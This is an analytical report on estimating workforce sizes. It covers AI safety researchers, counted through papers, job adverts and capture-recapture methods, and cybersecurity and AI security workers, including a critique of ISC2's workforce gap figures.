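Papers are easier to collect than CVs, and they record what someone actually worked on. To count safety papers, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their database searches until about 90 per cent of the results were relevant. This limited the number of irrelevant papers, but we don't know how many relevant ones the searches missed. They also had to leave out some topics, such as verifiability, because no search worked well for them.

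*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a much larger count, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), so the number more than doubled each year on average. McAleese's count of technical staff grew by 21 to 40 per cent a year, depending on the method, so the two counts are not measuring the same thing.

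Part of the difference may be real, because researchers who spend only some of their time on safety write papers but don't appear on staff lists. But growth in papers does not imply growth in people, for at least four reasons.

**Co-authors.** Dividing credit for each paper among its authors avoids counting it more than once. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) did this for institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced its count of company papers on generative AI from 2,157 to 1,527. Converting papers into FTE also requires knowing how much work a paper takes. If a safety paper takes half a person-year, the 1,282 papers from 2025 represent 641 FTE, and at two person-years each they represent 2,564.

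**One-time authors.** The number of people counted depends on how many papers someone must write to be considered a member of the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. The papers had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 (22 per cent) wrote two or more of them.

The choice matters even more for safety. Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety and another 3,792 whose work mixed safety and ethics. Counting both groups gives a field of 13,426, while counting only the pure safety authors with at least two papers gives 1,233. The lower figure excludes students who moved on and specialists who helped with a single experiment, but it also excludes newcomers whose second paper had not come out yet and researchers whose other work appeared in journals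 or as preprints, which the count leaves out.

**Relabelled work.** The number of safety papers can grow without anyone changing jobs. Silva and Oduro's rules classify research on resisting attacks as reliability when it concerns narrow vision models, and as safety when it concerns language models. A robustness researcher who switched from image recognition to chatbots between 2020 and 2025 therefore adds to the growth in safety papers while doing much the same work. Counting the new work as safety may be right, since it protects more capable systems, but the researcher is not a new recruit. Researchers can also add to the count by describing old topics in newer vocabulary, because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts.

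Which papers count as safety research is uncertain even in a single year. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's method classed only 27 per cent as safety and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. Changing the definition might leave the growth rate much the same, but it certainly changes the number of papers counted.

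Much safety research never reaches a conference. Juric and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a lot of interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that MIRI, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had decided not to publish most of its research. Arb Research used public information to review technical safety work in 2025, and said its review mostly captured work that people could already write up as papers.

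Companies have more reasons than most to keep their work private, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several. Safety methods can make a model more useful, so publishing them may help competitors. Details of a defence can help attackers. Some results might interest foreign governments, and sometimes nobody wants to spend time writing a paper.

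Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, about 31 a year. At one person-year per paper, that would imply about 31 safety researchers at the three companies, but McAleese counted 85 there in 2025. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, but this doesn't show that no one there was working on it. The first version of their study included only 61 papers because a fault in their code left out some relevant ones. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, still gives that figure.

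### Shares of publications and job adverts

Papers might still show what proportion of a company's researchers work on safety, even if they cannot show how many do. Strauss and colleagues found that work on safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of generative AI papers from five large companies, compared with 12 per cent of those from six American universities. Their category is wide and includes research on bias and on problems in deployed products.

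Safety's share of a company's papers equals its share of staff only if safety researchers publish at the same rate as their colleagues, and they probably do not. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If a company that publishes 20 safety papers and 180 others in a year stops publishing half of the others, safety's share of its papers rises from 10 to 18 per cent with no change in staff.

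*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) attempts the same comparison between companies over time. A language model judged from the titles whether each of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index concerned safety. The share that did was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

These trends are weak evidence of changes in staffing. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so two or three posts can shift its share for a given year. According to the analysis, Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal, and a blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index. Anthropic also publishes a good deal of alignment research on a separate site, which the analysis did not include, so some of the fall may only reflect where the company posts.

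One advantage of job adverts over papers is that companies cannot easily keep them secret and still recruit. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorised the open roles at the leading AI companies in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, both up sharply in a year.

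These figures describe hiring, and a company's current staff can look quite different. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advert for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's 21 chip-related roles were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, with roughly 50 for researchers of every kind. The analysis does not separate safety from other research, so it does not show how many of those 50 were for safety.

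Company structure also affects which jobs a company advertises. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google already has a sales force. Google presumably employs some of the security engineers who protect DeepMind's models too, so DeepMind has less need to advertise for them.

Job adverts are more useful for tracking one employer over time than for measuring the size of the field. If a company began to advertise three times as many interpretability posts without changing how it wrote its adverts, that would be decent evidence that its team was growing. But adverts show openings, so updating a headcount would also require figures for hires and departures.

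### Two lists that overlap

Each of these records misses people, and so does every staff list. Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many people are on neither, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

For people, the two catches are two lists. Suppose one list has n1 names, the other has n2, and m names are on both. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, then the first list should cover the same share of the second list as it does of the whole field, N:

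m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, one list has 600 staff of safety organisations, another has 500 authors with at least two safety papers, and 200 people are on both. The formula gives 600 × 500 / 200, or 1,500 people in total. The two lists contain 900 different people, so an estimated 600 are on neither. The margin of error from chance alone is small, about 130 either way.

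The larger risk is that the lists depend on each other. When being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose the staff of safety organisations are twice as likely as others in the field to have written two safety papers. A third of the staff (200 of 600) are on the author list, so a sixth of everyone else is. The 300 authors who are not on the staff list are then a sixth of 1,800 people, and the whole field is 2,400.

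The opposite dependence makes the estimate too high. If people outside the safety organisations were twice as likely to be authors as those inside, the 300 would represent only 450 people and the true field would be 1,050. This could easily happen with real lists, because company researchers appear on a staff list but publish less than they might, while university researchers publish a lot and often work for no listed organisation. But both lists also favour people who use the vocabulary of AI safety, which lowers the estimate. A third list, such as one drawn from CVs, would let an analyst test for some of this dependence.

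Errors in the lists also change the estimate. If spelling variants hid 40 of the 200 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,500 to 1,875. If 100 of the authors had left the field, and so appeared only on the author list, removing them would lower it to 1,200. Both lists also need to cover the same period and use the same inclusion rule, and the existing staff lists and paper counts do not yet do so.

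The overlap between lists cannot account for people who had no chance of being on one of them. A security engineer who protects model weights and never publishes cannot be on a list of authors, so the formula leaves out people like her, no matter how carefully someone matches the names.

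## Counting cybersecurity workers and those who protect AI systems

An engineer who guards a model's weights and never publishes is also a cybersecurity worker, and governments survey cybersecurity workers on a scale that nobody studying AI safety could afford. These surveys have not settled how many such workers there are. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) put the American total between 164,000 and 3,492,000. The report comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. Congress had told NCSES to find out whether national figures for cybersecurity were feasible, and NCSES hired the research institute RTI International to do the work.

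### From one occupation code to nine

US statistical agencies sort jobs into occupations, each with its own code. Only one code, for information security analysts, is wholly about security, but many people in other occupations do some of the same work. A network administrator who mostly sets up firewalls has the same code as one who mostly replaces cables.

NIST's NICE Framework breaks cybersecurity work down into nearly 1,000 work roles, skills and items of knowledge. It does not match the occupation codes, because it describes activities and one person may have several roles. It gives a good account of what cybersecurity is, but it sets no minimum number of roles or hours for someone to count as a cybersecurity worker.

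NCSES researchers searched O*NET, a federal database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, and identified nine occupations that involve security work: information security analysts, IT managers, systems analysts, network support specialists, network architects, network and systems administrators, database administrators, database architects, and a leftover group called "computer occupations, all other". They then looked up the nine occupations in three federal surveys. Each survey's low estimate counts only information security analysts, and its high estimate counts everyone in the nine occupations.

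| Survey | Who answers | Analysts only | All nine occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, 2022 | About 1.1 million workplaces | 164,000 | 2,430,000 |
| American Community Survey, 2022 | A sample of households | 192,000 | 3,492,000 |
| National Survey of College Graduates, 2021 | A sample of people with degrees | 126,000 | 1,885,000 |

The low end of the published range comes from employer data and the high end from household data. NCSES did not use the figure of 126,000 from data on college graduates as the low end because about a third of analysts have no bachelor's degree.

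Most of the range comes from differences in which occupations are counted. The household survey gives 17 per cent more analysts than the employer survey, whereas counting nine occupations instead of one within the same survey multiplies the total by 15 or more. Sampling error has a smaller effect still. The household survey reached 2,073 analysts, so chance alone would shift its estimate of 192,000 by about 5 per cent either way, or somewhat more because the sample is not a simple random one.

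The employer survey counts payroll jobs, so it counts a person with two such jobs twice and leaves out the self-employed. The household survey counts people and relies on how they describe their own work.

When nine occupations are counted, the two surveys differ by more than a million workers, and much of that difference comes from a mismatch in occupation codes. The Census Bureau, which runs the household survey, uses its own codes. NCSES matched the Census code for computer support specialists to the employer survey's narrower code for computer *network* support specialists. The Census group includes the help-desk staff who support ordinary users, and it has 697,000 people, compared with 169,000 in the employer survey's group. This mismatch accounts for half of the difference between the surveys. Without it, the top of the range would be just under 3 million. Most of the remaining difference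 comes from the leftover group, which is twice as large in the household survey.

Even the widest count leaves some people out. The graduate survey found 329,000 people with a certificate or licence in computer networking, administration or security, but only 178,000 of them worked in the nine occupations. Some of the others may have kept the certificate after moving to different work, but NCSES considers the figure strong evidence that there are cybersecurity workers outside those occupations.

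If we ignore those people, the calculation that NCSES needed to make is

W = A + s × C

where W is the number of cybersecurity workers, A is the number of analysts, C is the number of people in the other eight occupations, and s is the share of them who qualify. The low estimate sets s at zero and the high one sets it at one. Nobody has measured s, because no federal survey records how much security work people in those eight occupations do. In the employer survey A is 164,000 and C is 2,267,000. If everyone in C spent a tenth of their time on security, they and the analysts would supply about 390,000 FTE, but a headcount that included anyone who did any security work would still be 2.43 million.

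### Two private figures that agree

Most people who quote a figure for the American cybersecurity workforce use one of two private sources. CyberSeek, which the labour data company Lightcast builds with support from NIST and the trade association CompTIA, estimated 1.18 million workers in 2023. ISC2, a professional association that sells certifications, estimated 1.34 million. The two estimates differ by only 14 per cent, which looks reassuring compared with a range whose highest figure is 21 times its lowest.

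The agreement between the CyberSeek and ISC2 estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on federal labour data. Hogan, Dominguez Garcia and Arbeit (2024), in *Administrative Data Evaluation Report*, examined 12 private sources for NCSES. CyberSeek combines job adverts and online profiles with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies. ISC2 combines its own survey with three federal counts of businesses and jobs. Neither publishes enough of its model for others to reproduce it, and Hogan and colleagues could not confirm that any of the 12 sources met federal statistical standards.

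Two models that start from similar totals can have the same error. Suppose both multiply the number of security staff at a typical employer by the number of employers. If half of all employers have no security staff, and those employers neither answer surveys nor advertise security jobs, the models' estimates will agree, but both will be twice the true number.

As a rough test, the formula above implies that the private totals can be right within the nine occupations only if s is between 45 and 52 per cent on the employer survey's figures, or between 30 and 35 per cent on the household survey's. Values that high may be right for network administrators, but they are hard to believe for database architects and IT managers. The private totals could still be right if many cybersecurity workers are in other occupations, or if Lightcast and ISC2 count people who do only a little security work,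 but there is no way to tell without the models.

The private estimates also look more precise than they can be. CyberSeek (2025) put its first worldwide estimate at 4.97 million people, with a range of 4.4 to 5.5 million. That is about 11 per cent either way, even though most countries have poorer labour statistics than the United States. The range can hardly account for the choice of whom to include, which alone changes the American total by a factor of 15.

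People who reuse these figures sometimes confuse the size of the workforce with the number of unfilled jobs. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, cites ISC2 for an American workforce of 482,985 and compares it with 57,269 professionals in South Africa. ISC2 estimated about 480,000 unfilled American jobs in 2023, so Gorsky almost certainly mistook unfilled jobs for the workforce. The American workforce is 1.34 million, about 23 times the South African one rather than eight times, so the correct figure would have strengthened Gorsky's argument about Africa's disadvantage.

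### What official counts have added since

After another half-year of interviews, workshops and data reviews, Hogan, Dominguez García and Arbeit could not narrow the range (*Cybersecurity Workforce Data Initiative Assessment Summary Report*, 2025). They still did not know how far security work overlaps with the occupation codes. They propose asking workers directly, and had chosen 62 possible questions for a pilot survey planned for 2025. NCSES already asks graduates whether research and development is a main or a secondary part of their job. Asking the same question about security would measure s.

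The US government does not know how many cybersecurity staff it has. For *Cyber Workforce* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked 23 civilian agencies how many cyber workers they had as of April 2024. The agencies reported at least 63,934 federal employees and 4,151 contractors, but GAO called the figures incomplete and unreliable. The figures also cover more than cybersecurity, because the federal definition of cyber work includes IT in general. The audit left out the Department of Defense and intelligence staff.

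Part of the problem was that agencies had different rules for whom to count. The Environmental Protection Agency gives a cyber code to any employee who spends at least 10 per cent of their time on cyber work, while the State Department sets the threshold at 25 per cent. Seventeen of the 23 agencies had no defined threshold.

Other errors came from poor records. The Department of Agriculture reported 89 per cent fewer cyber staff than the government's personnel office had on file for it, because its head office could not see staff records from its component agencies. In 2019 GAO compared the codes of 120 IT positions at six agencies with their job descriptions and found that 63 did not match. The agencies have since acted on GAO's recommendations from that review, but they were still giving different answers in 2024.

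The reported number of contractors appears too low. Agencies reported $5.2 billion in labour costs for 4,151 contractors, or about $1.26 million each, compared with $147,000 for each federal employee. Some agencies probably knew what they had paid but not how many people had done the work. The Department of Education, for example, could report costs but not staff. If a contractor costs $250,000 a year, the same spending would pay for about 21,000 people, five times the number reported.

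In 2023, the government's personnel office launched a dashboard meant to give a single view of these data. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that five of six selected agencies were not using it, and neither was the personnel office.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes an estimate every year. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 143,000 people worked in cybersecurity roles across the economy in 2024, 5 per cent more than a year earlier. DSIT's researchers analysed job adverts from Lightcast and data on graduates, and interviewed recruiters and employers. Because CyberSeek also relies on Lightcast, the British figure is not independent evidence that this way of counting works. It is easier to challenge, though, because DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025 technical report* (2025) includes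 the criteria for accepting or rejecting a job advert. The growth rate may also be more reliable than the total if the method stays the same, since an error that inflates the total by a fifth every year does not affect the growth rate.

In a separate British count, DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2025* (2025) found 2,165 firms that sell cybersecurity products or services, with 67,300 full-time equivalent staff. That is less than half the number of people in British cybersecurity roles, although it presumably includes sales and office staff who have no such role. Most of the other people in cybersecurity roles protect the banks, hospitals and shops that employ them.

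### The people who protect AI systems

A list of AI security firms probably misses a much larger share. McAleese's list includes 21 FTE under AI security, about 3 per cent of its technical staff. They work at small groups that mostly test or defend other people's models, and the figure excludes the large AI companies' own security engineers.

Official statistics cannot show how many people protect AI systems. The American occupation codes date from 2018, and the next revision is due in 2028. Until then, an engineer who protects model weights will probably be recorded as an information security analyst or under "computer occupations, all other", a category of 416,000 people that also includes blockchain engineers.

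Job adverts give some idea of what the list leaves out. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) analyses AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Of the 645 posts at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 (48.7 per cent) had an information security tag, more than had tags for software engineering or research. At other employers, the share was about 12 per cent. The common claim that nearly half of the jobs at AI labs call for information security skills comes from this sample.

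The 314 are a share of the posts that 80,000 Hours chose to list, not of all the companies' jobs. The board carries posts that its staff think could have a large effect on AI risk, so it leaves out nearly all sales jobs and much ordinary engineering. The six companies had 645 posts on the board in three years, while the figures from Denain and Hutcheson imply that OpenAI alone had about 700 open roles in one week of March 2026. The staff also assign the tags, and a post can have several. Of the 314 posts, 129 also had the software engineering tag and 52 the research tag.

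The 314 posts are not a count of staff, and the companies will also have hired people without using the board. But 314 is 15 times the 21 FTE on the list, and only a large number of duplicate posts and departures would close that gap. These six companies are much more likely to have hundreds or thousands of people working on security than tens. It is harder to estimate how many of them protect AI systems in particular.

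CyberSeek reported that about 10 per cent of employers recruiting for cybersecurity jobs asked for AI skills. Most of those employers probably want someone who can use AI tools to defend an ordinary network, which is a different job from protecting an AI system. Applying the 10 per cent share to 1.18 million workers would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of 118,000 AI security specialists.

### How to build a better estimate

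A defensible estimate would start with a stated rule for whom to count. The rule might include anyone at a company developing advanced models who spends at least a quarter of their time protecting the models, their weights, or the systems that train and run them. The estimate should report full-time equivalents as well as headcount, because many security staff protect the models along with everything else the company owns.

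The next step would be to search professional profiles for the titles that security staff use, such as "security engineer" or "detection and response". The search would need more than one phrase, because results vary widely with the wording and the site. In February 2024, NCSES searched two job sites for "cyber security artificial intelligence" and got 599 results on Indeed and 1,845 on LinkedIn. A search for "data security" returned about 116,000 on Indeed and 2,000 on LinkedIn. Someone would have to read the profiles that the search finds and a random sample of the rest.

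Suppose a company has 5,000 staff. The search finds 300 people, and the analyst reads their profiles and finds that 200 work in security. The analyst then reads 400 randomly chosen profiles from the other 4,700 staff and finds two more security workers. At that rate, the search missed about 24 people, so the estimated total is 224. This check takes little work but is imprecise. With only two people found, the number missed could be anywhere from about 3 to 84, so a careful analyst would read more than 400 profiles.

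Job titles rarely show what a person protects, but team pages and the duties in job adverts can help sort the 224 people. Suppose 60 of them work full time on protecting model weights and training computers, while the other 164 look after laptops, offices and customer accounts and work on the AI systems for an average of a quarter of their time. The company then has 60 + 164 × 0.25, or 101 FTE, in AI security. Counting only the full-time group would give 60, and counting everyone would give 224. This is the same choice that NCSES faced between one occupation and nine, with a much smaller range.

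**Company filings** are the least useful of the three sources. American public companies must report cyber risks and incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, but Hogan and colleagues found that these disclosures do not explicitly include workforce data. A filing that gives the total number of employees would still show how complete the profiles are. If a company reports 5,000 staff and only 4,000 have profiles, the analyst could raise the estimate of its security staff by a quarter. This assumes that security staff are as likely as their colleagues to have a profile. They may well be less likely, because attackers use profiles to choose targets.

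The count would still miss several groups. Contractors do not appear on a company's team page, and GAO's audit shows that even the organisation that pays them can easily miscount them. Government staff who test or advise on the security of AI systems work for other employers, some of which are secret. Banks and hospitals that run their own AI systems also have people who protect those systems.

The largest omission is probably at the companies that own the data centres. Many engineers there protect the machines on which other companies train and store their models, but few have AI in their job title. An attacker who got past them could steal the weights without touching the developer's own network, so a count should not leave them out. But they would far outnumber everyone else in the total if it included all of them as AI security staff. It is best to report them separately, in FTE, using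 the share of their time that goes to AI customers, which only their employers could supply.

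## What a workforce gap figure means

Cybersecurity's shortage of workers gets more attention than the size of its workforce. The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, the association that also produced one of the two commonly quoted estimates of the US workforce, 1.34 million. In 2024 ISC2 put the worldwide workforce gap at 4.8 million people, almost as many as the 5.5 million it estimated were working in the field. In 2025 it published no gap estimate. AI safety has no comparable series of estimates, but people also say it has too few workers, and the history of ISC2's figure shows how to examine that claim.

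### Seven years of estimates

| Year | Workforce gap | Change in a year | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.93 million | | New model; 1,452 respondents |
| 2019 | 4.07 million | +39% | First estimate of the size of the workforce |
| 2020 | 3.12 million | −23% | 3,790 respondents |
| 2021 | 2.72 million | −13% | 4,753 respondents |
| 2022 | 3.4 million | +26% | Nearly 12,000 respondents |
| 2023 | 4.0 million | +17% | Higher estimate of the previous year's workforce |
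| 2024 | 4.76 million | +19% | 15,852 respondents, some with few security duties |
| 2025 | None | | 16,029 respondents |

The need for security staff probably did not rise by more than a third in one year and then fall by almost a quarter in the next. The pandemic may explain part of the fall. In 2021 the worldwide gap shrank again, although it widened in every region except Asia-Pacific (ISC2, 2021). A slow economic recovery in Asia-Pacific had reduced demand for security staff, according to PortSwigger's *Overall worldwide shortfall shrinks 400k to 2.7m unfilled positions*.

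Changes in method explain some of the rest. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Focus on Developing New Skills as Workforce Gap Widens* (2018) replaced older models that simply subtracted supply from demand with one that also accounted for the share of organisations with open positions, the expected growth of companies, and people who move into security from other work. A year later, ISC2 began to estimate the size of the existing workforce too (ISC2, 2022).

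ISC2 also seems to have revised its figures without making the revision easy to see. It put the workforce at 4,656,084 in 2022, and its regional figures for 2023 add up to 5,452,731, which is 17 per cent more. Yet it reported growth of 8.7 per cent for 2023, which is consistent with that total only if it had raised the 2022 figure to about 5.02 million. ISC2 may have revised the gap in a similar way, so the 17 per cent rise in the gap that the table shows for 2023 is doubtful.

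The people who answer the survey have changed too. In 2018 ISC2 required respondents to spend at least a quarter of their time on security. The same rule applied in 2020 (Security Magazine, *Study reveals cybersecurity workforce has grown to 3.5 million globally*, 2020) and in 2021. By 2024, 14 per cent of respondents spent less than a quarter of their week on security.

The share of survey respondents who said their organisation was short of security staff rose only from 63 per cent in 2018 to 67 per cent in 2024, while the estimated workforce gap grew by 63 per cent. Understaffed teams may each be short of more people than before, but much of the growth probably comes from the model that turns survey answers into a world total.

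### How ISC2 calculates the gap

ISC2 first calculates a figure for the United States by combining its survey with government counts of businesses, its adjusted versions of other organizations' estimates, and projections from its own earlier figures. It uses the American figure as a baseline for most other countries because they have no reliable outside estimate.

The formula for the gap is in an appendix to ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024):

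gap = (D − W) − (E − L)

D is the number of cybersecurity staff that organisations would like to employ over the next 12 months, and W is the number they employ now. E is the number of people who will enter the field in those 12 months, and L is the number who will leave it. ISC2 does not publish its values for D, E and L.

ISC2 describes D in two ways. In the formula, it is the number of people organisations "would like to employ" over the next year, but elsewhere in the study it is the number they need to secure themselves properly. A manager might hope to hire two people next year but believe that proper security would take ten. Neither number depends on whether the organisation has the money to hire. ISC2 states that hiring freezes and layoffs do not change how many people an organisation needs.

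The formula can therefore turn job losses into a larger gap. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 security staff and would like 1,300, and expects 80 people to enter the field and 50 to leave. The gap is 300 − 30, or 270. Now suppose employers lay off 100 people and cut recruitment, so that only 20 will enter. The gap becomes 400 + 30, or 430. It has grown by 59 per cent although nobody wants more staff than before and 100 experienced people are looking for work. (The rise would be smaller if ISC2 counted those 100 as entrants, but it does not explain how it treats them.)

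In 2024, the worldwide security workforce grew by 0.1 per cent and the gap by 19 per cent, while a quarter of survey respondents reported layoffs in their security departments. The layoff figure is a share of respondents, not firms, and large employers, which make cuts more often, are heavily represented in the survey.

The effect is clearer in the figures for individual countries, which ISC2 (2024) published separately. Adding a country's gap to its workforce gives the total number of workers it needs, and ISC2 calculates the world total the same way.

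| Country | Workforce, 2023 to 2024 | Gap, 2023 to 2024 | Total needed, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,338,507 to 1,298,804 | 482,985 to 504,307 | 1,821,492 to 1,803,111 |
| United Kingdom | 367,300 to 349,360 | 73,439 to 93,349 | 440,739 to 442,709 |
| Germany | 455,951 to 439,243 | 104,660 to 120,348 | 560,611 to 559,591 |

The British gap grew by 27 per cent, but the total need grew by less than 0.5 per cent. In the United States and Germany the gap widened although the total need fell. In all three countries the gap grew mainly because fewer people had jobs.

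China and India account for 3.12 million of the worldwide gap of 4.76 million, and for 80 per cent of its rise since 2023. Without them the gap was 1.64 million, up 10 per cent. ISC2 left both countries out of its workforce estimate because it had no reliable data on them, but it kept them in the gap. About 1,100 of the respondents lived in China or India. Since the gap formula subtracts the current workforce, it is hard to see how ISC2 could apply it to two countries whose workforce it could not estimate.

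The claim that the world needs 10.2 million cybersecurity workers is also flawed. ISC2 reached that total by adding a workforce of 5.5 million, which excludes workers in China and India, to a gap of 4.8 million, which includes the shortages there. For the countries in both estimates, the total is about 7.1 million and the gap is 23 per cent of it, compared with 47 per cent of ISC2's total.

### Why adverts give a much smaller number

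ISC2 warns that its workforce gap is not an estimate of job openings, but many people read it as one. PortSwigger's headline called the 2021 gap "unfilled positions", and MSSP Alert's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Gap Grows to 3.4 Million People* (2022) described the next year's gap as the difference between open jobs and qualified workers. NCSES also listed ISC2's 2023 gap for the United States under unfilled positions. Gorsky's figure of 57,269 South African professionals is also a gap, not the size of the workforce. ISC2 put South Africa's workforce at 177,802, so the American workforce was about 7.5 times as large, not 23 times.

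Searches of job sites find far fewer adverts than the private figures for 2023, which were about 480,000 from ISC2 and 570,000 from CyberSeek. When NCSES searched for "cyber security" on 26 February 2024, it got 13,701 American results on Indeed and 54,584 on LinkedIn.

Part of the difference is between a day and a year. CyberSeek added up the openings over 12 months, whereas a search finds what is open at one moment. The two are related by

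open at once = adverts in a year × days each stays up / 365

If an advert stays up for 45 days, which is only an assumption, 570,000 adverts a year means about 70,000 are open at once. At 30 days it is about 47,000. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 338,138 American adverts in 2024 after removing duplicates, or about 42,000 at a time on the 45-day assumption. LinkedIn's count is similar to these estimates, so it does not differ much from CyberSeek's.

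The number of results also depends on the wording of the search. "Network security" gave 14,403 results on Indeed and 69,853 on LinkedIn, while "cyber security engineer" gave about 4,000 on each. The sites do not disclose how their search engines choose results. Adding up the results of several searches would count some adverts more than once.

Duplicate and inactive adverts have the opposite effect, so even the small counts may be too high. An employer may advertise one job on several sites, or list a remote job in a dozen cities. Some adverts are for jobs that don't exist. Bradbury (2024) reported in *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* that Michael Figueroa of the freelancing platform Toptal argued that these "ghost postings" significantly inflate the numbers. Eric Mann, a former head of security, said recruiters had told him they posted such adverts so that job seekers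 would not forget the company. Mann applied for about 20 jobs a week for nine months and often got no reply. Nobody in Bradbury's article had measured how common ghost postings are.

A year's total also includes jobs that employers advertise only to replace someone who left. American employers placed those 338,138 adverts in a year when their security workforce shrank by about 40,000, according to ISC2's estimate.

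None of these corrections brings ISC2's figure down to the number of job adverts. Its American gap for 2024 was about nine times LinkedIn's count, because most of the gap is staff whom respondents think their organisations should have but whom the organisations are not trying to hire. Budget explains much of this. In the 2024 survey, 39 per cent of respondents gave lack of money as the top reason for being short of staff, replacing lack of talent as the most common answer.

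Surveys of teams are no easier to convert into a number of vacant posts. ISACA (2025), another certification body, found that 65 per cent of cybersecurity teams had unfilled positions, but this counts a team with one empty post the same as a team with 50. *Cyber Talent Gap Widens as Hybrid Skill Demand Outpaces Supply* (Deccan Chronicle, June 2026) reported a stronger claim from the consultancy Accenture, that 46 per cent of cybersecurity positions were vacant. If that were true of the United States, which has 1.3 million cybersecurity workers, about 1.1 million posts there would be empty, nearly three times the number of adverts that CyberSN counted in all of 2025. ISC2's 2024 gap is 46.6 per cent of its estimate of the total workforce needed. The similarity may be a coincidence, but relabelling the gap as vacancies would also produce it.

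*US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that American employers placed 235,786 cybersecurity job adverts in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4 per cent fewer than a year earlier and the fewest in the four years of the series. CyberSN's researchers could not tell whether employers wanted fewer people or 2025 had been unusually strong. Adverts for AI security engineers rose by 268 per cent over the same period, so a total for the whole profession can hide a different trend in the small part that protects AI systems.

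### The quarrel over the 2024 figure

Ira Winkler, a security executive and early ISC2 member, attacked the 4.8 million figure in October 2024 LinkedIn posts that Bradbury describes. Winkler accused ISC2 of "pushing a false narrative of a plentiful job market" when people who had lost their jobs were often searching for six months to more than a year. Winkler argued that ISC2's strategy was to bring more people in even though its own survey showed layoffs and a stagnant workforce.

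In reply, Andy Woolnaugh, ISC2's head of corporate affairs, told Bradbury that ISC2 had no need to report the number of available jobs because other organisations already did, and that it wanted to "keep the conversation on growth". Jon France, its chief information security officer, said this was the first time the workforce had stagnated while the need kept growing, and conceded that the result felt "a little jarring".

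The replies answer the charge of falsehood better than the charge of misleading people. ISC2 did define the gap, and anyone who reads the appendix will not expect 4.8 million vacancies. But few people read appendices, and by 2024 the press had been reporting the gap as open jobs for at least three years. Someone deciding whether to pay for a cybersecurity course needs to know how many employers are hiring, and Woolnaugh's answer doesn't give that number.

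A security manager who spoke to Bradbury anonymously thought both sides were right. Every time his company measured its staffing, it found too few people, a shortage that would have added to ISC2's gap. But the company had no money to hire more, no openings and no intention of creating any.

Others pointed to ISC2's interests. Jonathan Care, an analyst, read the figure as suggesting that the gap would close if only more people held an ISC2 certificate. ISC2 does benefit when people believe that employers are desperate for qualified staff, which is a good reason to check its method. But the problems with China and India, or with layoffs, would be just as serious if the figure came from an organization with nothing to sell.

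### A year without a gap

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), published in December 2025, gave no gap estimate. ISC2 explained that respondents in 2024 and 2025 had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. In ISC2's announcement (2025), its acting chief executive, Debra Taylor, said the most pressing concern "isn't headcount but skills". A survey by the training company SANS Institute (2026) also put skills first.

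The answers shifted in that direction. The share of respondents who reported critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 per cent in a year. The share who thought their team had the right number of people rose from 30 to 34 per cent, and the share who thought it had too many doubled to 4 per cent. A third said their organisation lacked the budget to staff the team adequately.

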